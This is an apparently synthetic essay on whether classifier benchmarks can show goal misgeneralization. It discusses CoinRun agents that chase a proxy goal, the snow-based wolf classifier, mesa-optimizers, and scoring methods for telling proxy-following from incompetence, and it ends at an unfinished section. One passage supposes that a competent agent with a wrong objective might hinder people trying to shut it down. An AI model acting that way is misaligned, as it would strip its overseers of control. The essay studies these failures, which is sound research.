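# Can supervised classification benchmarks show goal misgeneralization?

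## Classifiers, shifted test data and two ways to fail

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. The standard examples come from game-playing agents, which choose a series of actions to earn a reward. For example, a character may still run and jump well but head for the wrong place. However, much of what researchers know about how trained models behave in new conditions comes from classifiers, simpler systems that assign each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier might label a photograph "wolf" or "husky", and a text classifier might label a film review "positive" or "negative". Researchers disagree about whether a classifier can have a wrong goal and whether an accuracy score could reveal one.

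If supervised classification benchmarks can show goal misgeneralization, many existing tests are relevant to a safety problem that people otherwise study in small game worlds. If not, a poor score on those tests indicates a more ordinary failure to generalize.

### How a classifier picks up the wrong rule

Researchers train a classifier on inputs with the correct labels attached. For each input, the model computes a probability for every possible label. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. To score the finished model, researchers run it on new inputs and take the most probable label for each. Accuracy is the fraction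 of test inputs labeled correctly.

Test inputs usually come from the same source as the training inputs, because researchers set aside part of a single collection of photographs for testing. High accuracy on that part shows that the model has done more than memorize, but it is weak evidence about photographs from anywhere else. A difference between the training data and the test data is called a distribution shift. Such shifts are routine in deployment, where a model may encounter images from another hospital's scanner, another country's roads or another season.

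Shifts cause trouble partly because the penalty depends only on the model's output probabilities, not on how the model computed them. Suppose the designers want the model to label each image by the animal in it (the intended rule), but labelling by the background gives the same answers on every training image (a proxy rule). Both rules then receive the same penalty, so the training data doesn't determine which one the model learns. That depends on which rule the model's architecture and training procedure make easier to learn. When several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, the problem is called underspecification.

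The textbook example is a classifier that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built in 2016 for a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions. They deliberately chose twenty training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled sixty other photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten of the students said they trusted the model, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction.

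Those two mistaken photographs are conflict items, test inputs on which the intended rule and the proxy rule give different labels. The other eight pictures could not help the students, because a model that used the animals and one that used the snow would have labelled them identically. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin staged the example, so it doesn't show how often real training data has this flaw. It does show that a model can follow a proxy rule consistently and still score fairly well on a test with few conflict items.

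One can say that the classifier never learned to tell wolves from huskies, so its errors show a lack of ability, or that it became a good snow detector when snow was the wrong thing to detect. Both descriptions fit every label it produced. The two kinds of failure are easier to tell apart in a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of the screen and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates new levels, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward actions that brought reward. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Training ran for 200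 million time steps over 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave any reward. So throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

At test time the experimenters put the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies and clearing obstacles as competently as before, but earning little reward. An agent that walks into the first enemy or gets stuck in a pit also earns little, but that is a capability failure, because the agent no longer does anything competent under the shift. The reward total alone does not distinguish the two cases. A person watching the screen can tell them apart immediately, and Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test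 based on whether a goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does. They call the goal that best fits an agent's behavior its behavioral objective, as opposed to the intended objective.

Seeing the coin had some influence on where the agents went, even when the coin had never moved during training. An agent that only runs right will still bump into a randomly placed coin now and then, so a raw count of coins collected is hard to interpret. The experimenters therefore made the coin invisible and measured how often the agent would have touched it anyway, which gives the rate at which a policy blind to the coin would miss it. Agents whose training had never moved the coin missed it less often than that, so the usual summary of this experiment, "the agent ignores the coin", is a little too strong. A behavioral objective is the goal that best fits an agent's behavior,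 and running right fit the behavior of these agents closely but not exactly.

An agent that heads right to the end of a level might have learned the wrong goal of moving right, or the wrong goal of reaching the tall wall that the coin used to be beside. To tell which, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward and is used to train the component that picks the moves, produced its highest estimates for positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin did not significantly affect those estimates. One training run had produced different proxies in two parts of the same system, so researchers should be careful about attributing a single goal to a network based on a handful of its outputs.

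Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how many of their levels had a randomly placed coin. For each agent, they separately counted how often it died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the second outcome far rarer, and more randomization reduced it further, so the agents were evidently able to learn to aim for the coin. The original 100,000 levels varied widely in terrain, but the coin was always at the end, so training could not distinguish aiming for the coin from aiming for the end. The equivalent remedy for the wolf classifier would be to add a few photographs of wolves on grass to its training data.

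In a maze game from the same suite, however, where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese, the experimenters let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. An agent can evidently keep following a roughly correct proxy despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

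Another maze experiment is closer to classification because position played no part in it. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and so between shape and color. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines and not gems. If they had wanted it to seek yellow things, the same behavior would have been a success. Training was consistent with both goals, so whether the agent learned the wrong one depends on an intention that someone has to supply from outside the data.

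### Robustness as two quantities

The idea behind these experiments comes from an earlier short post, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), on a forum for AI safety research. The post came from Mikulik's work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. Training selects such a model for its results on the base objective, the one the designers score, so it should do well on familiar inputs. Mikulik was concerned that it could score badly on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. It might break, or it might competently achieve something other than the base objective.

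People normally treat robustness as a single measure of how well a system keeps working when conditions change. Mikulik proposed two measures, which he loosely labelled capabilities and alignment. More robustness is always better on the single measure, but with two, more robust capabilities help only if the objective carries over as well. For some systems, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A capable agent with the wrong objective might, for instance, hinder people who try to shut it down, which a confused agent would not manage to do.

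People still use the single number because they can measure it by subtracting performance on the base objective after the shift from performance before it. In the post, Mikulik offered the two-axis version as an intuition and saw no "obvious way to ground its two axes in measurable quantities".

A reader who signed as William_S suggested a way to measure the capability axis. The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from the system's behavior under the shift, what reward the system seems to be pursuing. It then trains a fresh system to do equally well by that reward and counts the training steps needed. The more steps this takes, the more competence the first system had kept. Nobody has to judge by eye whether the behavior looks skilled, but inferring the reward is difficult because many different rewards are usually compatible with the same behavior.

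CoinRun later provided a rough measurement for each axis, with one count for deaths and stuck characters and another for missed coins. Both came from a single game, and the deaths were counted on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually in its old place. A missed coin was counted only if the agent also reached the end of the level, so each counted miss showed that the agent still had the skill. The terminology was still unsettled at the time. An earlier presentation of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, used the phrase "objective robustness failures", and some discussions still use it for what is now called goal misgeneralization.

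### "This image is only a classifier"

In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked whether there were any examples of capability failures that were not also objective failures. Another said yes and posted a picture of a misclassified panda, with the remark "This image is only a classifier." The classifier contained no mesa-optimizer, so the failure could only be one of capability.

A very weak but carefully crafted change to an image can make a neural network take it for something completely different. The essay *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* recounts how two papers, one by Christian Szegedy and colleagues and one by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, showed this well-known weakness of image classifiers. In the famous example from the second paper, a network labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with great confidence after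 a change that no human eye would notice.

The asker was not satisfied and asked why this should count as a capability failure rather than an objective failure "if we think of the objective as 'classify pandas accurately.'"

A third participant, a doctoral student of the roboticist Anca Dragan, explained the panda differently. During training, the classifier had lowered its penalty by using fragile features of the images, which predict the label well but which a tiny change can overturn. It had done what the penalty rewarded, and the penalty did not give it a full incentive to be robust. The student's example of a clear capability failure was a robot that plans by search. Engineers write the robot's reward function by hand, so its objective is known, and in a new setting it may still do badly because the search cannot find a good plan. The asker made the same argument about the robot, asking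 whether this was also an objective failure if the objective is "maximize reward". The student conceded that any failure can be moved up a level in this way. If we assume that the robot plans perfectly and work backwards from its clumsy movements, we can find some odd reward function that those movements maximize. But the student thought this went too far. People often distinguish incompetence from contrary aims because they have more to go on than a single piece of behavior, and with a trained model one can run further experiments, such as a little additional training or a differently worded request. The student also thought the distinction was worth making because capability failures may well fade as models grow, while alignment failures may get worse.

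Neither of the quick answers about the panda holds up well. The lack of an internal search would settle the matter only if a system needed one to have a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues say it doesn't, and that their own agents do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. "Classify pandas accurately" describes what the designers wanted. If falling short of that is enough for an objective failure, then every wrong label is an objective failure and none is a capability failure. To claim that the classifier competently pursued a different goal, one has to name that goal. The experimenters could do this for their agents ("move right"), but nobody in the thread did it for the panda. The wolf classifier at least has a candidate. Langosco and colleagues themselves say the two kinds of failure are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, which is how classifiers are trained, and their example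 is adversarial images like the panda.

That thread mixes three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether a classifier can have a wrong goal at all, which depends on what a goal is and whether labelling by the snow amounts to having one. The second is whether, if so, a test could detect the wrong goal. Accuracy on new photographs might fall by the same amount for a model that tracks snow perfectly and for one that merely handles the new photographs badly. The third is whether we could learn anything about agents from a result on classifiers. Someone might prove that a network labels by the snow and still not know what a system that plans and acts would do if it had learned a proxy.

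## The argument that a classifier has no goal to get wrong

The argument is that a classifier has no goal, so it cannot have the wrong one, and a bad score on shifted data only means that it labels badly. Nobody seems to have set this argument out in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from two sources. One is the similar remark that the misclassified panda came from "only a classifier". The other is Langosco and colleagues, who lend the argument support because they find capability failures and goal failures hard to separate in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, they write, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment responds to actions (its dynamics), and the goal roughly corresponds to the reward.

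1. A system shows goal misgeneralization only if it stays competent under a shift and uses that competence for a goal other than the intended one.
2. To show this, one must be able to specify the system's goal separately from its skill at reaching the goal.
3. A classifier can only pick a label from a fixed list, so its only goal is to pick the correct label.
4. A classifier that mislabels shifted inputs is therefore failing at the goal it was meant to have.
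5. So its errors are capability failures, and no score on a classification benchmark can show goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the separation is difficult rather than impossible. They describe classifiers that rely on unreliable features and agents that pursue the wrong goal as two forms of "competent misgeneralization".

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false as stated because a list of labels doesn't determine a goal. But a defender can replace it with the weaker claim that a classifier's labels give us no way to separate its goal from its skill, and that claim is harder to rebut.

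### What a list of labels leaves open

A list of labels fixes what a model can output, but not the rule by which it chooses. Two labels can be assigned to ten photographs in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies could output only "wolf" or "husky", and a classifier that used the animal's features would have had the same two options.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much underspecification lets the rules differ in practice. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies had the same training data and list of labels, and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting parameters.

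On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The researchers found something similar in ten versions of a model that grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type.

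D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from ones in which the training data favors the proxy rule. Their example of the latter is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so a network that ignored the ink could have scored worse in training. In underspecified cases, the intended rule would have scored as well as the proxy in training, as aiming for the coin would have in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues cite underspecification to explain their results.

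So the label list does not determine the objective. But the ResNet experiment doesn't show that any of the 50 networks had a wrong goal. A network that scores 17% on pixelated images may simply be worse at recognizing pixelated objects than one that scores 22%. Different seeds produced different rules, but whether any of those rules counts as a goal remains an open question.

### The view that goals require search

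A defender of the argument can drop the label list and appeal to what happens inside the model. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behavior alone cannot show whether a system does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any search, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but such networks are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization". On this view, most classifiers serve a purpose but have no goal of their own.

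Hubinger and colleagues also give a rough model of when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different strategy. Training has a total budget P of optimization, measured in bits, and spends f(x) of it to build a network that can do x bits of search for itself. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it meets. The optimization available in each situation is then

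(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and search becomes the better choice. This happens in chess and Go, where most positions in a game are new. Labelling photographs is mostly different, because the features that identify one wolf also help identify the next, which violates the model's assumption that nothing carries over. This is some reason to expect ordinary classifiers to do little search.

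The argument is weakest where it moves from "no search" to "no goal". In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Hubinger later allowed that capabilities and objectives can generalize separately in agents that do not obviously search. The CoinRun agents may be an example. They were feedforward networks with no memory from one frame to the next, so each decision mapped one screen image to one move from a fixed list. An image classifier has the same form. If no network of this form can have a goal unless someone finds a search inside it, then CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, is in doubt too.

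### A reward that every classifier maximizes

The stronger version of the argument needs no claim about what goes on inside the model. Let f be any classifier, and let f(x) be the label it gives to input x. Define a reward for giving label y to input x:

R_f(x, y) = 1 if y = f(x), and 0 otherwise.

f receives the maximum reward, 1, on every input. It is therefore optimal for R_f on the training data, on shifted data and on pictures of random static, however absurd its labels are. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same construction for the bottle cap, whose "objective" is to behave like a bottle cap, and consider it trivial.

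The argument is a problem, though, for definitions that Hubinger published in 2020, which start from a system's behavioral objective. A system has *objective robustness* if the best policy for its behavioral objective would also be acceptable under the objective it was trained on. It has *capability robustness* if it performs well on its behavioral objective even under distribution shift.

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of inputs like its training data, but on only 60% after a distribution shift. If we infer its objective from its behavior, we can arrive at R_f. The classifier scores 100% on R_f, so its capabilities are intact, and the 40% of labels it gets wrong are all objective failures. If we instead fix its objective as "label correctly", a perfect policy for that objective would make no mistakes, so the objective is fine and the same 40% are all capability failures. The classifier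 is the same in both cases, so the two axes that Mikulik proposed have become one, the error rate, and the analyst chooses whether to call it objective failure or capability failure.

Other candidates lie between these extremes. The classifier might agree with the rule "say wolf if there is snow" on 98% of the shifted photographs. It then looks very competent at following a rule the designers did not want, so we can again separate capability from objective. But R_f fits better, at 100%, so we need a reason to prefer the snow rule.

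Work on agents usually avoids this difficulty by naming the candidate goals in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, formalizes goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning by starting from an intended goal and a proxy goal. A defender of the argument wants to know whether anything in a classifier's behavior could justify choosing one candidate over the trivial one.

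### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a test that uses only a system's behavior to decide whether it makes sense to credit the system with a goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper defines a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. The test compares how probable the observed behavior is under each description.

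Write y for the system's outputs and x for its inputs. Each possible device d gets a prior weight w_d and each possible goal u gets a prior weight w_u, and each set of weights adds up to 1. Averaging over each set gives two probabilities for the same behavior:

M_dev(y | x) = Σ w_d · P(y | x, d)

M_agt(y | x) = Σ w_u · P(y | x, u)

If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

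P(agent | x, y) = M_agt / (M_agt + M_dev).

Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent description still fits its paths better, on average, than the device description.

They tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better fit.

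| Path | Agent description | Device description | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Starts in an unfamiliar place and wanders (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the goal misgeneralization row, the gap of 15.9 means that the agent description makes the path about eight million times more probable than the device description does, even though the path leads to the wrong square. For the wandering path, both descriptions fit badly and the device description is slightly better. The method therefore separates the two failures. These were easy cases, however, because the experimenters generated the paths by fixed recipes instead of taking them from trained agents.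 The devices could also detect only the kind of cell directly ahead. If they could have detected the direction of the usual goal square, a short list of reactions would have produced the misgeneralizing path too.

The method works on a grid because a single goal, such as reaching a particular square, predicts every step from any starting point, if we assume that the system can find a short route. A device description has to account for each step separately, so each further step along a direct route is more evidence for a goal.

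A classifier takes only one step per input. Suppose it chooses among K labels, and each candidate goal makes exactly one label the best for a given image. Let W be the total prior weight of the goals that favor the label it actually gave. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by averaging over all error rates from 0 to 1, which gives the best label a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining K − 1 labels. The formulas for a single decision then reduce to

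M_agt = W/2 + (1 − W) / (2(K − 1))

M_dev = 1/K.

With two labels, the label the classifier gave has probability one half whether or not the classifier is an agent, whatever the value of W, the prior weight on goals that favor that label. The label therefore doesn't change the probability that the classifier is an agent. With 1,000 labels, the odds in favor of "agent" are 500 to 1 if every candidate goal favors the label given, 1 to 1 if one in a thousand does, and about 1 to 2 if none does. Because W is set in advance, the choice of candidate goals and their weights determines the answer.

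The goal "label by the snow" has a matching device, "if there is snow, say wolf; otherwise say husky". If we allow both the same rate of error, they give the same probability to every possible series of labels. The odds between them therefore stay at the ratio of their prior weights, even after ten thousand photographs, although Orseau and colleagues expect the influence of the priors to fade in general as observations accumulate. The goal is also no shorter to describe than the device, because there is no route to plan once we know which label counts as best; the action is simply to give that label.

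Orseau and colleagues discuss two similar cases. They consider a thermostat borderline because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The snow classifier is close to this case. The second case is a system that moved along the walls of their grid. It might seem to want to avoid walls, but the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path much better, with a negative log probability of 20.1 against 45.6.

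There is also no standard way to set the weights. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which compares its own method with this one, mentions weighting all goals equally or giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe. The choice can matter a good deal. Orseau and colleagues note that if the priors penalize devices for computing time but don't penalize agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalizing complicated goals twice as heavily to compensate. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

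### The same problem with agents

The obvious objection to the trivial reward is that it can be applied to any system. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this while examining whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

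For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner makes the two compatible. One can always pick the planner that produces π no matter what the reward is. Three degenerate pairs are always available:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere, so that the person wants nothing;
- a greedy planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does;
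- a planner that always takes the *lowest* immediate reward, with the same reward made negative.

The greedy pair applies the one-step derivation for classifiers to every moment of a person's life. It implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, so someone who misses a train must have wanted to miss it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude such pairs. In any reasonable programming language, a few short operations turn a policy into one of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are always among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no complexity, so a sensible account of a person's wishes is about as simple as its exact opposite. They argue less formally that sensible accounts are more complicated than degenerate ones, citing how much people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that inferring anyone's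 goals requires assumptions about goals and rationality that cannot come from observation alone.

The result also applies to the CoinRun agent. Under a reward of 1 for each move it actually makes, the agent is optimal even when it falls into a pit. The stronger version of the argument therefore rules out too much. If the existence of R_f means that a classifier has no goal distinct from its skill, then agents and people have none either, and goal misgeneralization never happens.

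This reply is good but incomplete, because the trivial reward is easier to exclude for agents. We can assume that an agent's rewards attach to outcomes, such as standing on a certain square, and that the agent is fairly good at obtaining them. All the candidate goals in Langosco and colleagues' grid were rewards for reaching a square, which excluded the trivial reward from the start. A classifier's label has no further outcome within the task, so a reward can depend only on the pairing of the input with the label. "Label by the animal", "label by the snow" and R_f therefore have the same form. To exclude R_f, we have to say which features of a picture may figure in a goal. Most people would readily accept snow, but it is much less clear whether they would accept the fragile pixel patterns in the panda example.

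The two kinds of failure are not always separate in agents either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Correcting false estimates reduces both kinds of failure, because judging whether a target is reachable is part of an agent's competence, and an agent that judges better is also less likely to adopt a bad target.

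Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", raised a broader objection in a 2020 comment on Hubinger's definitions. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. He preferred not to separate the two so sharply. If he was right, every kind of system will have borderline cases, and classifiers will differ from agents only in having more of them.

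### Scoring the candidates, and looking past the labels

If we accept that someone has to nominate the candidate goals, we can measure how well each one fits a classifier. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure and explicitly includes classification in its framework. The measure compares two predictions of what a system will do. One is a uniformly random guess, and the other assumes that the system pursues a given goal with some level of competence but is otherwise as random as possible. The goal's score is how much the second prediction improves on the first in average log probability, using the level of competence that predicts best.

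For two labels, the score depends only on the share a of inputs on which the classifier agrees with the candidate rule:

score = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) + log 2.

The score is 0 when a = 0.5, about 0.19 when a = 0.8 and 0.69 when a = 1. Suppose a wolf classifier that always follows the snow is tested on photographs in which the snow and the animal indicate the same label 80% of the time. "Label by the snow" scores 0.69 and "label by the animal" scores 0.19. Both would score 0.69 on the training photographs, where the two rules never disagreed. Items on which the rules conflict therefore make it possible to distinguish them by score, and the difference is a matter of degree.

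The trivial reward also scores 0.69, so the measure does not rule it out. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A classifier cannot change the animal or the weather in a photograph, so the only goals left for it concern how its label relates to the picture. The formula also ignores direction, so a classifier that always gave the wrong label would score 0.69 for labelling by the animal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could attach a minus sign to results worse than chance.

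These methods all work from a record of inputs and outputs, and so does the derivation of R_f. Researchers who have the trained network can do more. If they could reverse-engineer its computation, they might find out which features it uses and whether it performs any search, although MacDermott and colleagues considered that kind of analysis to be in its infancy in 2024. Training the model a little further and seeing what changes, as raised in the discussion of the panda, would take less work.

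Suppose two networks both call a husky in snow a wolf and give identical labels on every test photograph. R_f is the same for both. Suppose we then train each briefly on a hundred correctly labelled photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, and test them on new ones. If one soon labels the new photographs correctly while the other needs as many examples as an untrained network would, the first could probably already tell the animals apart but was going by the snow anyway. The second probably could not tell them apart at all. We could not have seen this difference in their original labels. The inference isn't certain, because the first network might have learned what a husky looks like from the hundred photographs. Training an untrained network on the same photographs gives some idea of how much a network can learn from them.

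## What accuracy on shifted data can and cannot tell apart

Retraining a network, even briefly, requires access to its parameters, and most published results on shifted data consist only of accuracy scores. Suppose the intended rule and a proxy rule have both been specified, and a classifier scores poorly. Whether the score can show if the classifier is following the proxy or has stopped doing anything competent depends on which test items the score covers and how many labels the classifier can choose from.

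### When a rule and a guess score the same

Let a be the share of test items on which the two rules give the same label, and suppose the intended rule's label always counts as correct. A classifier that always follows the proxy rule then scores a. A classifier that guesses among K equally common labels scores 1/K on average. (A trained network normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so "guessing" here means only that its labels have nothing to do with the correct ones.)

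With two labels and a = 0.5, both classifiers score 50%. Researchers often balance their test sets so that each kind of animal appears equally often on each background. On such a test, a classifier that relies entirely on the background scores the same as one that has learned nothing. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that was supposed to tell horses from zebras but had learned only to detect a watermark. It labelled an image "zebra" if the watermark was there and "horse" if it wasn't. It scored 100% on the watermarked test set, but on clean images it called every animal a horse and scored 50%, as a broken classifier would.

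If a = 0.1, the proxy follower scores 10% and the guesser still scores 50%. A score well below chance is therefore evidence that the classifier is following a rule. Even with 20 test items, a guesser gets two or fewer right only about once in 5,000 tries. A two-label classifier that is wrong 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time if we swapped its labels, so it must be responding to something in the pictures that is related to the answer. The score alone doesn't show what that is. To find out, the experimenters have to know what changed between training and test and be sure that nobody mixed up the labels.

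Many proxy followers are less consistent than this. If a classifier follows the proxy rule on a share p of items and the intended rule on the rest, its accuracy is

1 − p(1 − a).

With two labels, accuracy falls below 50% only if p(1 − a) is more than 0.5. Even on a test of only conflict items, where a = 0, the classifier has to follow the proxy more than half the time to score below 50%. A score above chance is therefore not evidence that a classifier avoids using proxies.

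The correct labels also have to be balanced. Many researchers report worst-group accuracy, which *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) defines as the lowest accuracy on any combination of correct label and proxy feature. One such group might be water birds photographed on land. A collapsed classifier that calls everything a land bird scores 0% on that group without using the background at all. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports 32.2% for the worst group in a standard bird dataset. That figure alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier relied on the background, even though it is below 50%.

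### Three ways to score 70%

Two classifiers that choose between two labels can both score 70% for different reasons when tested only on conflict items. One follows the proxy rule 30% of the time and the intended rule otherwise. The other guesses 60% of the time and follows the intended rule otherwise, so it gets 40% of the items right by following the rule and another 30% by luck.

The two classifiers score differently on items where the rules agree. Following the proxy gives the right answer there, so the partial proxy follower scores 100%, while the guesser still scores 70%. Average accuracy over both kinds of item hides this difference. If half the items are conflict items, the partial proxy follower scores 85%, but so does a classifier that guesses on 30% of all items. Worst-group accuracy also hides the difference, because both of the original classifiers score 70% on that measure.

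Comparing the two kinds of item can still mislead if conflict items are harder to perceive. Researchers may have to make a picture of a wolf on a beach by pasting in a cut-out wolf, which may leave odd edges or lighting. Suppose a third classifier ignores backgrounds but guesses on 60% of the conflict items because it can't make out the animals. It scores 70% on conflict items and 100% on the rest, the same as the classifier that follows the proxy 30% of the time.

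To separate these, we need test items that are equally difficult but lack the proxy, such as the same cut-out animals on plain gray. The classifier that can't make out the animals still scores 70% on them. The partial proxy follower scores 100% if it classifies every item by the animal, or 85% if it guesses on the items where it would otherwise have used the background.

| Classifier (two labels) | Conflict items | Items where the rules agree | Proxy removed, same difficulty |
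|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proxy on 30% of items | 70% | 100% | 85% to 100% |
| Guesses on 60% of all items | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Guesses on 60% of hard-to-see items | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Such items can be hard to make. For the horse and zebra classifier, a missing watermark meant "horse", so an image without one wasn't neutral. An animal on a plain gray background may also look strange enough to confuse a network in a new way.

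Another check uses pairs of images that differ only in the proxy, such as the same digit in two colors. Surner and colleagues compute the share of pairs on which a classifier's label changes. That share is 30% for both of the first two classifiers in the table, the partial proxy follower and the guesser. The guesser guesses separately at each image in 60% of pairs, and its two guesses differ half the time. When we replace a helpful background with a misleading one, the proxy follower's changes all go from right to wrong, while the guesser's go from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong. Researchers who use pairs should therefore report the direction of the changes as well as their number.

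### What more labels add

With two labels, every error on a conflict item matches the proxy rule, because there is only one wrong label. Examining these errors therefore gives no information beyond the accuracy score.

With ten labels, counting how many answers match the proxy's label adds a good deal of information. Suppose a classifier follows the proxy on 30% of conflict items and gives the correct label on the other 70%. A second classifier that guesses at random on some items and is correct on the rest would have the same accuracy if it guessed on a third of them, since one guess in ten is right by luck. Its guesses fall evenly on the ten labels, so about 3% of its answers match the proxy's label and about 27% are some other wrong label. The proxy's label is therefore nine times as common in the first classifier's answers as in the second's.

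If a model guesses at random among K labels, its errors match the proxy rule's label one time in K − 1 on average, which is one in 9 for ten labels and one in 999 for a thousand. To distinguish guessing from following the proxy, researchers score each conflict item twice, once against the intended rule's label and once against the proxy's. This also helps with items that are hard to see, because poor visibility causes errors but doesn't usually push them toward the proxy's label.

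Real errors aren't spread evenly across the K − 1 wrong labels. A network that can't make out a wolf is more likely to call it a husky than a toaster. If "husky" is also the proxy's label, some of the errors that match the proxy will come from ordinary confusion. How often the network gives that label to the same images when the proxy is absent is therefore a better baseline than 1 in K − 1.

### Digits in the wrong color

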